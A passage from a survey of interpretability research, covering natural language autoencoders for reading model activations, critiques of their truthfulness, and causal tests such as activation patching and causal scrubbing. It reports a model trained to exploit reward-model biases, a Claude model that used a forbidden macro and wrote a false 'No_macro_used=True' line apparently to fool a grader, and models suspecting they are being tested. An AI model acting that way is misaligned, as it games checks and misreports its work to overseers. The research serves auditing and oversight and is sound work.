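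4. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes new descriptions of activations and earns a higher reward the smaller the reconstructor's error. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the new descriptions.
5. A penalty grows as the verbaliser's choice of words drifts away from the style it learned in the warm start. This keeps the descriptions in readable English, which accurate reconstruction doesn't require.

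Without the warm start, some early runs descended into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained. If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average of all activations, then

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15. The score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of what the text says is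 true, because the formula compares vectors and never examines a claim.

The researchers looked for two shortcuts the pair might have used. The verbaliser could have hidden information in a code that only the reconstructor could decode, but the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. The verbaliser could also have copied the original text. It sometimes quotes whole sentences, but its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, which makes them shorter than the training texts.

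### Editing a rhyme and auditing a model

To find out whether the descriptions have anything to do with the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, before the model has written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference *Δ* between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

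*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *Δ* / ‖*Δ*‖,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, which is closer to the test Gao proposed, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

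Adding the word "mouse" to a description might just make a model more likely to write "mouse", so the researchers tried an edit that did not name the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and applied the difference at one position in the prompt. Odd answers were much more common after this edit than after a random change of the same kind. The behaviour was sensitive to details such as the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

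In the most practical test, an audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from invented documents that included a fictitious Oxford study. An auditing agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

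An auditor who succeeds one time in seven is still useful if the alternative almost never succeeds. But the result doesn't establish that the activations contained the explanation. The researchers made the verbaliser from the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. The activation may have indicated only a suspicious recipe, and the verbaliser may have supplied the rest from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge, which is consistent with this possibility. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, and explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

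Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. NLAs confabulate, meaning they confidently state falsehoods. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Such claims stayed about as common throughout training, while the writing got worse. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and a verbaliser powerful enough to write fluent English can also infer things the activation does not contain. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. The method also takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, because each activation requires hundreds of tokens of description.

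### Identifying a state and describing it

Anthropic's announcement defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that this definition confuses identifying a state, by giving enough information to pick it out from others, with describing what it does. Reconstruction requires only identification, so an explanation can meet the definition and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him but be wrong about what he did.

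They illustrate this with an imaginary description, which claims that a state becomes active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can locate the activation from the mention of apologetic words, three versions of the description compare as follows.

| Description | Identifies the state | Says what the state does | Reconstruction |
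|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic words; the model is deciding to soften bad news | yes | yes, truly | accurate |
| Apologetic words | yes | no | equally accurate |
| Apologetic words; the model is estimating the reader's social class | yes | yes, falsely | nearly as accurate, if the added words barely move the result |

Deleting the clause about bad news doesn't worsen the reconstruction here, because the reconstructor can rebuild the activation without it. In other cases the clause might help, but a false clause that brought the reconstruction equally close to the activation would score just as well. An experimenter could tell the three versions apart by changing the state and watching the model's answers, since only the version that mentions bad news correctly predicts the effect of the change.

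Šekrst and Geld argue that the rhyme and reward experiments do not refute this argument, even though editing the words in a description changed what the model did. In their view, the edited words identified a different activation for the reconstructor to produce. The researchers learned what that activation did by adding the difference between the two activations to the model and observing its answers, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld also question whether the reward experiment revealed a belief. The added vector may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt, and a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain answers could have responded to it in the same way as a belief.

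Their argument applies to real cases, such as a training exercise in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions called this line a trick to mislead the grader. The transcript confirms that the line was there and that it was false, but neither the transcript nor the reconstruction score confirms that the model meant to deceive a grader.

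Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the score is sensitive to truth by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. An example of a related false claim is an NLA mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle, when the text concerns Korean historical records but never names that source. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim comes to the right subject, and that true claims do best because they are usually closest. Both trends were noisy, and every deleted claim concerned the text the model had read, so the test did not cover claims about what a state was for.

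### How little a false detail costs

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated identification from discrimination in an experiment with 40 conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the NLA's own description and up to eight rival descriptions into vectors. A description won a comparison if its vector was closer to the real activation.

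When the rival descriptions were of other conversations, the correct description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then used rivals that differed from the correct description in only one, two or four claims. For a conversation about complying with trademark law, the only change in the rival was "copyright" in place of "trademark". Against rivals with one altered claim, the correct description won 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. This comparison used only 35 conversations, and the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance. Across the three levels of alteration, its win rate ranged from 56.4% to 64.4%.

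One false word adds little to the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstructor's vector only slightly, and almost at right angles to the existing error. The vector misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees. Similarly, someone 22 miles west of a town who walks 1.6 miles north ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 miles from it. Denamganaï measured an average increase of 0.06 degrees for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, and a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

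The descriptions carry a weak signal about the altered claims. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without checking that the claim became false, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time, slightly less often than against the deliberately false rivals. The comparison also favoured the NLA in one respect, because the reconstructor had trained alongside the verbaliser and could compare each rival with the real activation, while a person monitoring the model sees only the text.

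But the experiment's result is harder to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own description was true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions from a released NLA built on the same model are rarely true. They had a language model divide the descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text that the model being described had been reading. For Qwen2.5-7B, 92.6% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect a reconstructor to favour either.

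Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where a mismatched activation would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction 1. Only about 2% of the claims made a noticeable difference (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). He treats this as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. When he tried it on a topic he knew the activation contained, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. The score held up when he paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he masked the words that carried their content. The reconstructor evidently relied more on the general subject than on particular facts.

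One reason may be that the activation contains few of those facts. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple formulas for reading information out of an activation. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered the general subject about 18% of the time from a single position, and specific facts only about 6% of the time. A verbaliser that reported only what the activation contains would leave out the missing facts, but it would get no more reward for this than for guessing.

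Dingeto also built artificial texts from templates, so he knew exactly what each one contained. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstruction. When he used a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser, most of the coded wording stopped helping, while true claims still helped. Such codes seem less important in the released NLA. Denamganaï had another model reword the NLA's descriptions without changing their meaning, and the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards that of a different conversation.

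### Useful texts full of errors

The NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested confabulated heavily, but their descriptions still contained a good deal of information. Another language model, given only the description, had to identify properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model the NLA describes | Properties identified correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
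|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows how both can be true. The text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description still shows that the text is revealing somebody's real name, which is enough to recognise the right continuation. The last column may also overstate the errors, because a claim about what the model was going to write next could be correct without having support in the text it had already read.

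Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in Claude models. The two teams used different models and methods of judging claims, so their results may not conflict, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues also cite Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who found that different warm starts led to similar reconstruction scores but descriptions that differed in plausibility.

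Part of the problem is that the reconstructor must give a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description rules out north and south. This halves the possibilities, but east and west are opposites and average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before and the verbaliser gains no reward. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, a description that rules out north now helps, because the activation probably points east. On Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, while the share of properties identified correctly hardly changed.

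The best evidence that NLAs reveal something new comes from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They chose three facts about documents that help to predict the next word but that a chatbot has probably not learned to report: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, for each fact in 32 different ways. It answered either from the document itself or from only the NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations, taken at random points in the document. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the document.

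The verbaliser received only the activations, so it must have extracted evidence from them that Qwen3-8B could not use when given the document directly. This is a real achievement, but it depends on the reader, as tests of simulatability do. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the same facts from the documents much more accurately than Qwen3-8B, so the descriptions could add less.

All three facts concern the document, and a description can include them without showing how the model uses them. Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to measuring this. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from an NLA description whether the square had misled it. The researchers determined this by removing the square and asking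 the question again. Scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor the researchers' improvements to the method raised them further.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs did not help readers predict the effects of editing a prompt. In other tests, training seemed to remove useful information from the descriptions. As training continued, they became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser has limited space, and a detail that matters to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction.

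If training for reconstruction doesn't reward truth, developers can reward it separately. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. Accuracy rose substantially and little else got worse, except that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Another limitation is that the judge could check only claims about the text.

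Dingeto instead changed the model under study. He trained it with additional simple predictors so that chosen facts would stay easy to read from its activations. On his artificial texts, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that were in the text rose from 6% to about 45%. But the method works only for facts chosen in advance, and it shows that the model stores those facts, not that it uses them. Changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour.

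### What defenders can still claim

On this evidence, NLAs are useful but limited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and checking important findings by other means. Their experiments support this advice, since general and recurring claims were more often true. This approach worked well when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This finding doesn't depend on the accuracy of any particular description.

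Defenders can also point out that an NLA makes explanations easier to test. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing the clause about what a state does and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the reconstruction score was no evidence for that clause. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two outputs to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld also want NLAs to report what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and to mark the latter as a hypothesis until it has passed such a check.

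The hardest cases are those where nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The signs became more common when researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect suspicions that a model doesn't express. They prefer this to asking the model afterwards, because the model might lie, or might become suspicious only when asked.

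Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that registered only artificial wording or benchmark format would have responded to all of these changes in the same way. To distinguish a belief about being tested from a reaction to artificial wording, researchers would need cases in which the two lead to different behaviour, and a better reconstruction score would not provide such cases.

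## Causal tests: intervening on the parts of a model

Šekrst and Geld would test a claim about a state's purpose by changing the state and watching the model's behaviour. Researchers have developed more precise versions of this test for explanations that describe an algorithm with several steps that depend on one another.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher claims that it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *c*. She cannot confirm this from the network's answers, because they would be the same if it started with *b* + *c*. She therefore runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity of those neurons. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3) and, partway through, replaces the activity of the same neurons with the recorded values. If she is right, the network now has a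 partial sum of 9 instead of 3. It then adds *c*, which is still 3, and answers 12 instead of 6.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The input (1, 2, 3) is the base and (4, 5, 6) is the source. Several other answers would count against her claim. An answer of 6 would suggest that the neurons play no part in the sum. An answer of 9 would suggest that they hold only one of the three numbers, and 15 that they already hold the total.

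An answer of 12 would not prove her right, though, because the network would also answer 12 if the neurons held *b* + *c*. The swap would then bring in 11, and the network would add 1. These two inputs can't distinguish the hypotheses because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any pair adds 6. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, her hypothesis predicts 13 and the rival predicts 16. The choice of swaps is therefore as important in a causal test as the choice of inputs is in a behavioural one.

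Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. If *M* is the network, *A* the algorithm, *x* the base and *s* the source, then

interchange accuracy = share of the pairs (*x*, *s*) for which *M*(*x*, with the state from *s*) = *A*(*x*, with the value from *s*).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that when the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures whether the outputs agree. The modular-addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, but about 163 million possible swaps for each state, one for each pair of base and source.

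### When an algorithm explains a network

Geiger and colleagues use such swaps to define when an algorithm explains a network. Under their theory of causal abstraction, matching interventions on the algorithm and the network must give matching results. An alignment specifies which interventions match. It assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and specifies which patterns of activity in that group represent each value of the variable. The groups cannot overlap, and they need not include every neuron in the network.

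An alignment can simplify a network by ignoring some neurons, treating several as one variable, or treating different values as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last option with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecks at a target because the target is crimson, since the bird would also peck at a scarlet one.

One of their own examples shows how demanding the definition is. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers using three neurons:

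*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y*₃ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

output = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃) / 2.

For the input (1, 4), the neurons have the values 0, 3 and 5, and the output is 4. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network to an algorithm that first decides whether *x*₁ is larger, then outputs *x*₁ if it is and *x*₂ if it isn't. They align the decision with *y*₁ and *y*₂.

This algorithm gives the right answer for every input, but it fails an interchange test. On the input (5, 2), *y*₁ and *y*₂ hold 3 and 0, which represent the decision that the first number is larger. If a researcher inserts these values into the run on (1, 4), the algorithm predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs (3 + 0 + 5)/2 = 4. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of this network by the paper's own definition, although the paper presents it as one. An algorithm that computes the difference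 between the two numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result would correctly predict the output after this swap and every other.

Few explanations of real networks will match the network exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. Interchange accuracy is one such measure.

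The researcher still has to find an alignment. In early versions of the method, she had to guess which neurons to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess could make her miss structure that was there. A later method, distributed alignment search, learns the alignment. It rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, each a weighted mixture of neurons, and trains the rotation so that swapping values in those coordinates has the effects the algorithm predicts.

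Geiger and colleagues studied a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Nothing in the trained network's weights visibly corresponded to these steps, but the researchers report that the search found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted the network.

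### Replacing everything that should not matter

Causal scrubbing replaces states in ways that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention usually inserts a state that should change the answer. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They treat a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations can be replaced without affecting its behaviour.

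Suppose again that certain neurons hold only *a* + *b*. Their activity on (1, 2, 3) should then be interchangeable with their activity on any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). Neurons that the hypothesis gives no role can take their values from any input at all. To scrub the network, a researcher goes through it replacing each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. She then measures how much performance survives:

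share recovered = (*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_original).

Here *L* is the loss, and *L*_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.5 after scrubbing and 8.0 after shuffling, the share recovered is 4.5/5, or 90%. As with the similar score for sparse autoencoders, a very bad baseline inflates the result.

Scrubbing gives a hypothesis a worse score if it omits something the network needs. If the neurons also carry necessary information about *c*, replacing their activity will make the answers worse. But an uninformative hypothesis can still score well. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the performance without explaining anything. A good score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

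Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance. In both cases, the tests helped the researchers refine their explanations.

### From Austin to Sacramento

The best-known swap in a large language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The researchers traced this answer using a replacement model, and the trace suggested that Haiku first represents Texas and then uses this to reach Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento".

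Suppressing the Texas features alone would have been a weaker test, because "Austin" could have disappeared either because the features represented Texas or because the researchers had broken something the answer depended on. Swapping in the California features tested a prediction about which new answer would appear. The swap is also relevant to the worry that a cross-layer transcoder could describe a two-step process as a single step, or the reverse. If the model had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, inserting the California features should not have produced the capital of California.

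The result doesn't rule out a direct link that works alongside the two-step route. It also doesn't show how the model gets from a state to its capital, since the California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. A researcher could check this by asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, which is Houston. If the features represent the state itself, the same swap should change the model's answer to Los Angeles.

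### One definition or two

All of these tests compare predicted outputs with actual ones, as tests of the behavioural definition do. One could therefore argue that the causal account is just the behavioural definition with interventions added to the inputs. Instead of predicting the output for an input *x*, the reader predicts it for *x* together with an intervention *i*:

share of the pairs (*x*, *i*) for which *R*(*D*, *x*, *i*) = *M*(*x*, *i*).

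If *i* is always "change nothing", this is the original score. Geiger and colleagues' theory fits this reading well. They treat giving a model an input as an intervention too, and they represent behaviour as a causal model with only two variables, an input that causes an output. A mechanistic explanation adds variables between the input and the output, as Woodward's account would suggest.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, published in May 2026, supports the same reading with a single measure of error. It proposes that explanations should consist of parts that someone can describe separately and put back together. If *f* is one component of the model and *f̂* is the version that someone reconstructs from its explanation alone, the requirement is

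*d*(*f*, *f̂*) ≤ *ε* for every component *f*,

where *d* measures the error and *ε* is the largest error allowed. If researchers measure *d* only on naturally occurring data, a small error shows that the explanation fits what the component normally does. If they include data from interventions, a small error shows that the explanation is causally faithful. The measure is the same in both cases, and only the data differ.

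Suppose a component adds two quantities, *u* and *v*, that are equal in all ordinary text. The description "doubles *u*" correctly gives the component's output on that text. If an experimenter changes *v* alone, only "adds *u* and *v*" still gives the correct output.

The case for two definitions depends on the words "for every component". A table that listed a network's output for every input under every intervention would give a reader a perfect score on the extended test, but it would not describe any part of the network. It would be a larger version of Block's conversation machine. Such a table does not meet the compositional framework's standard, because nobody could use it to reconstruct the components one by one. According to the paper, checking the error only on the model's overall inputs and outputs establishes no more than behavioural faithfulness.

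Similarly, a causal abstraction test requires someone to first align the algorithm's variables with groups of neurons. The description "adds modulo 113" has no internal variables, so it cannot be tested this way.

A defender of the single definition could answer that a limit on length already excludes the table. Any short description that predicts the effects of every internal change would probably have to describe the parts, because the reader would need to know how each change spreads through the network. This is plausible, but someone still has to specify which part of the description stands for which part of the network, and that translation is neither an input nor an output. The causal account is therefore best understood as using the behavioural method of scoring while also requiring the description to have parts and a translation that links them to the model's parts.

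### When any translation is allowed

This extra requirement can turn out to be empty, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Early work on causal abstraction assumed that each variable has its own neurons, and distributed alignment search assumes that it has its own directions after a rotation. But the general definition allows any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of variables, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues show that with this freedom, a perfect match exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

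- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some state would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a distinct state in the network, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state. It can then convert each swap into whichever state makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. Such a map is in effect a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

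The theorem affects whether to use one definition or two. An algorithm can pass the causal test only if it gives the same outputs as the network. If every algorithm that gives the same outputs also passes, the causal test accepts exactly the algorithms that a behavioural test would, at least where the theorem's assumptions hold. The two definitions then differ only in whatever limit researchers place on the translation.

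The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps for Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. In their task, a text mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should complete the text with "Juana". The algorithm chooses the name using a single internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

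With the flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% for untrained models of every size, which have random weights and cannot do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be made to fit them after training, though less well than before. A random network contains no algorithm for working out who received a mango, so the map must have supplied it.

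The choice of map also affects claims about where a network stores a variable. In a small network that compared two pairs, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher using only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the results of the two comparisons in a usable form. With flexible maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

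One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These gave more believable results than flexible maps in the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A flexible map with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the fit of linear maps improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. There is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into their theory, and treat the right kind of map as a question for experiments.

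Another reply is to test the map on new data. Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible map succeeded on new examples that used names from training but failed when the names were new, as one would expect if it had memorised cases. So this test can miss a bad map if the new data are too similar to the training data.

The most promising reply is to count the translation as part of the explanation. In the compositional framework, the length of an explanation includes the description of the model's components, how they connect, and how they relate to human concepts. A map that stores its answers case by case would be very long, so a limit on total length would exclude it for the same reason that it excludes a lookup table. But the length of the translation is hard to measure, and in the framework it is partly subjective because it depends on which concepts the interpreter already has. Researchers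 had a similar debate about probes and never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Lesions and unnatural states

A causal experiment can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the translation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Because engineers know exactly how this chip works, Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right conclusions.

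In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and recorded which of three video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, but no transistor is devoted to a game. Each contributes to a basic operation, such as adding two digits or storing a bit, and one game may depend on an operation that another does not need. A neuroscientist who got such a result from a brain might wrongly conclude that she had found the part responsible for *Donkey Kong*.

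The experiment is a serious objection to the idea that every causal finding provides understanding. Disabling the transistor does stop *Donkey Kong*, and someone who knows this can predict the effect of that intervention, but she has still misunderstood what the transistor does. A defender of causal abstraction can reply that disabling a part is a poor test of its function. A proposed algorithm has to specify what happens when the part takes each of its possible values. "Carries a one to the next digit" specifies this, unlike "the *Donkey Kong* transistor", and would hold in every program that uses the circuit. This reply works only if the researcher already has the better hypothesis, because the test does not suggest what the part might be doing.

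Interventions can also put a model in a state it never normally enters. Suppose a neuron's activity always lies between 4 and 6, and later layers depend on this. If an experimenter sets the activity to 0, the output may become nonsense even if the neuron's small variations carry no information. A swap is safer because the value comes from a real run. Geiger and colleagues restrict their interchange analysis to states that some input produces, and leave the meaning of other states undefined.

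Even values from real runs can form combinations that rarely occur together. This does not matter in the three-number example, because the network would also have a partial sum of 9 and a remaining 3 on (4, 5, 3). But few texts would lead a language model to represent Dallas as the city and California as the state at the same time. Its response to the conflict might reveal little about how it answers ordinary questions.

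How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation, as it does with unrealistic inputs. An engineer who plans to steer a model by altering its activations needs to know what happens in states the model would never reach on its own. Someone who wants to know how the model normally answers questions should give those states less weight. Excluding them may also help with Sutter and colleagues' problem. Their third assumption requires only that some state would lead to each output, not that any real input produces that state, so the exclusion might rule out some of the maps that make the test trivial.

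### Matching the claim to the evidence

Many disputes about causal tests arise because researchers claim more than their experiments could show. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels concern what occurs together, what happens when someone makes a change, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

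| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model decides here whether to refuse |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often it refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new ways of tricking the model |
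| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, a high score for a neuron's label is only observational evidence, whereas the change from Austin to Sacramento is evidence from an intervention. The change shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but the model may have other ways of reaching it.

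Joshi and colleagues make a related distinction between sufficient and necessary causes. If replacing the state of one component changes the answer, that component is sufficient to change it. But another component might have the same effect, or might take over if the first stopped working. Replacing the first component's state therefore doesn't establish that the model needs that component or that it is the only mechanism, though researchers imply both when they call it "the mechanism".

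To show that a component is necessary on a particular prompt, a researcher has to know what the model would have answered without it. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims like this are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one component disabled and everything before it unchanged, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. A single rerun doesn't establish a general rule about other prompts, and the researcher still has to decide what should replace the component's output and whether later parts may compensate.

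Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the experiments justified. For example, some researchers reported an intervention and then wrote that a component "encodes" a concept or that they had found "the circuit". The count depends on how literally one takes such words, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gaps between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

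They also illustrate why the available experiments limit what anyone can conclude. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a researcher can choose between two explanations of a network only if she can find an input or an intervention for which they predict different results.

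## Same behaviour, different mechanism: how far evidence fixes the explanation

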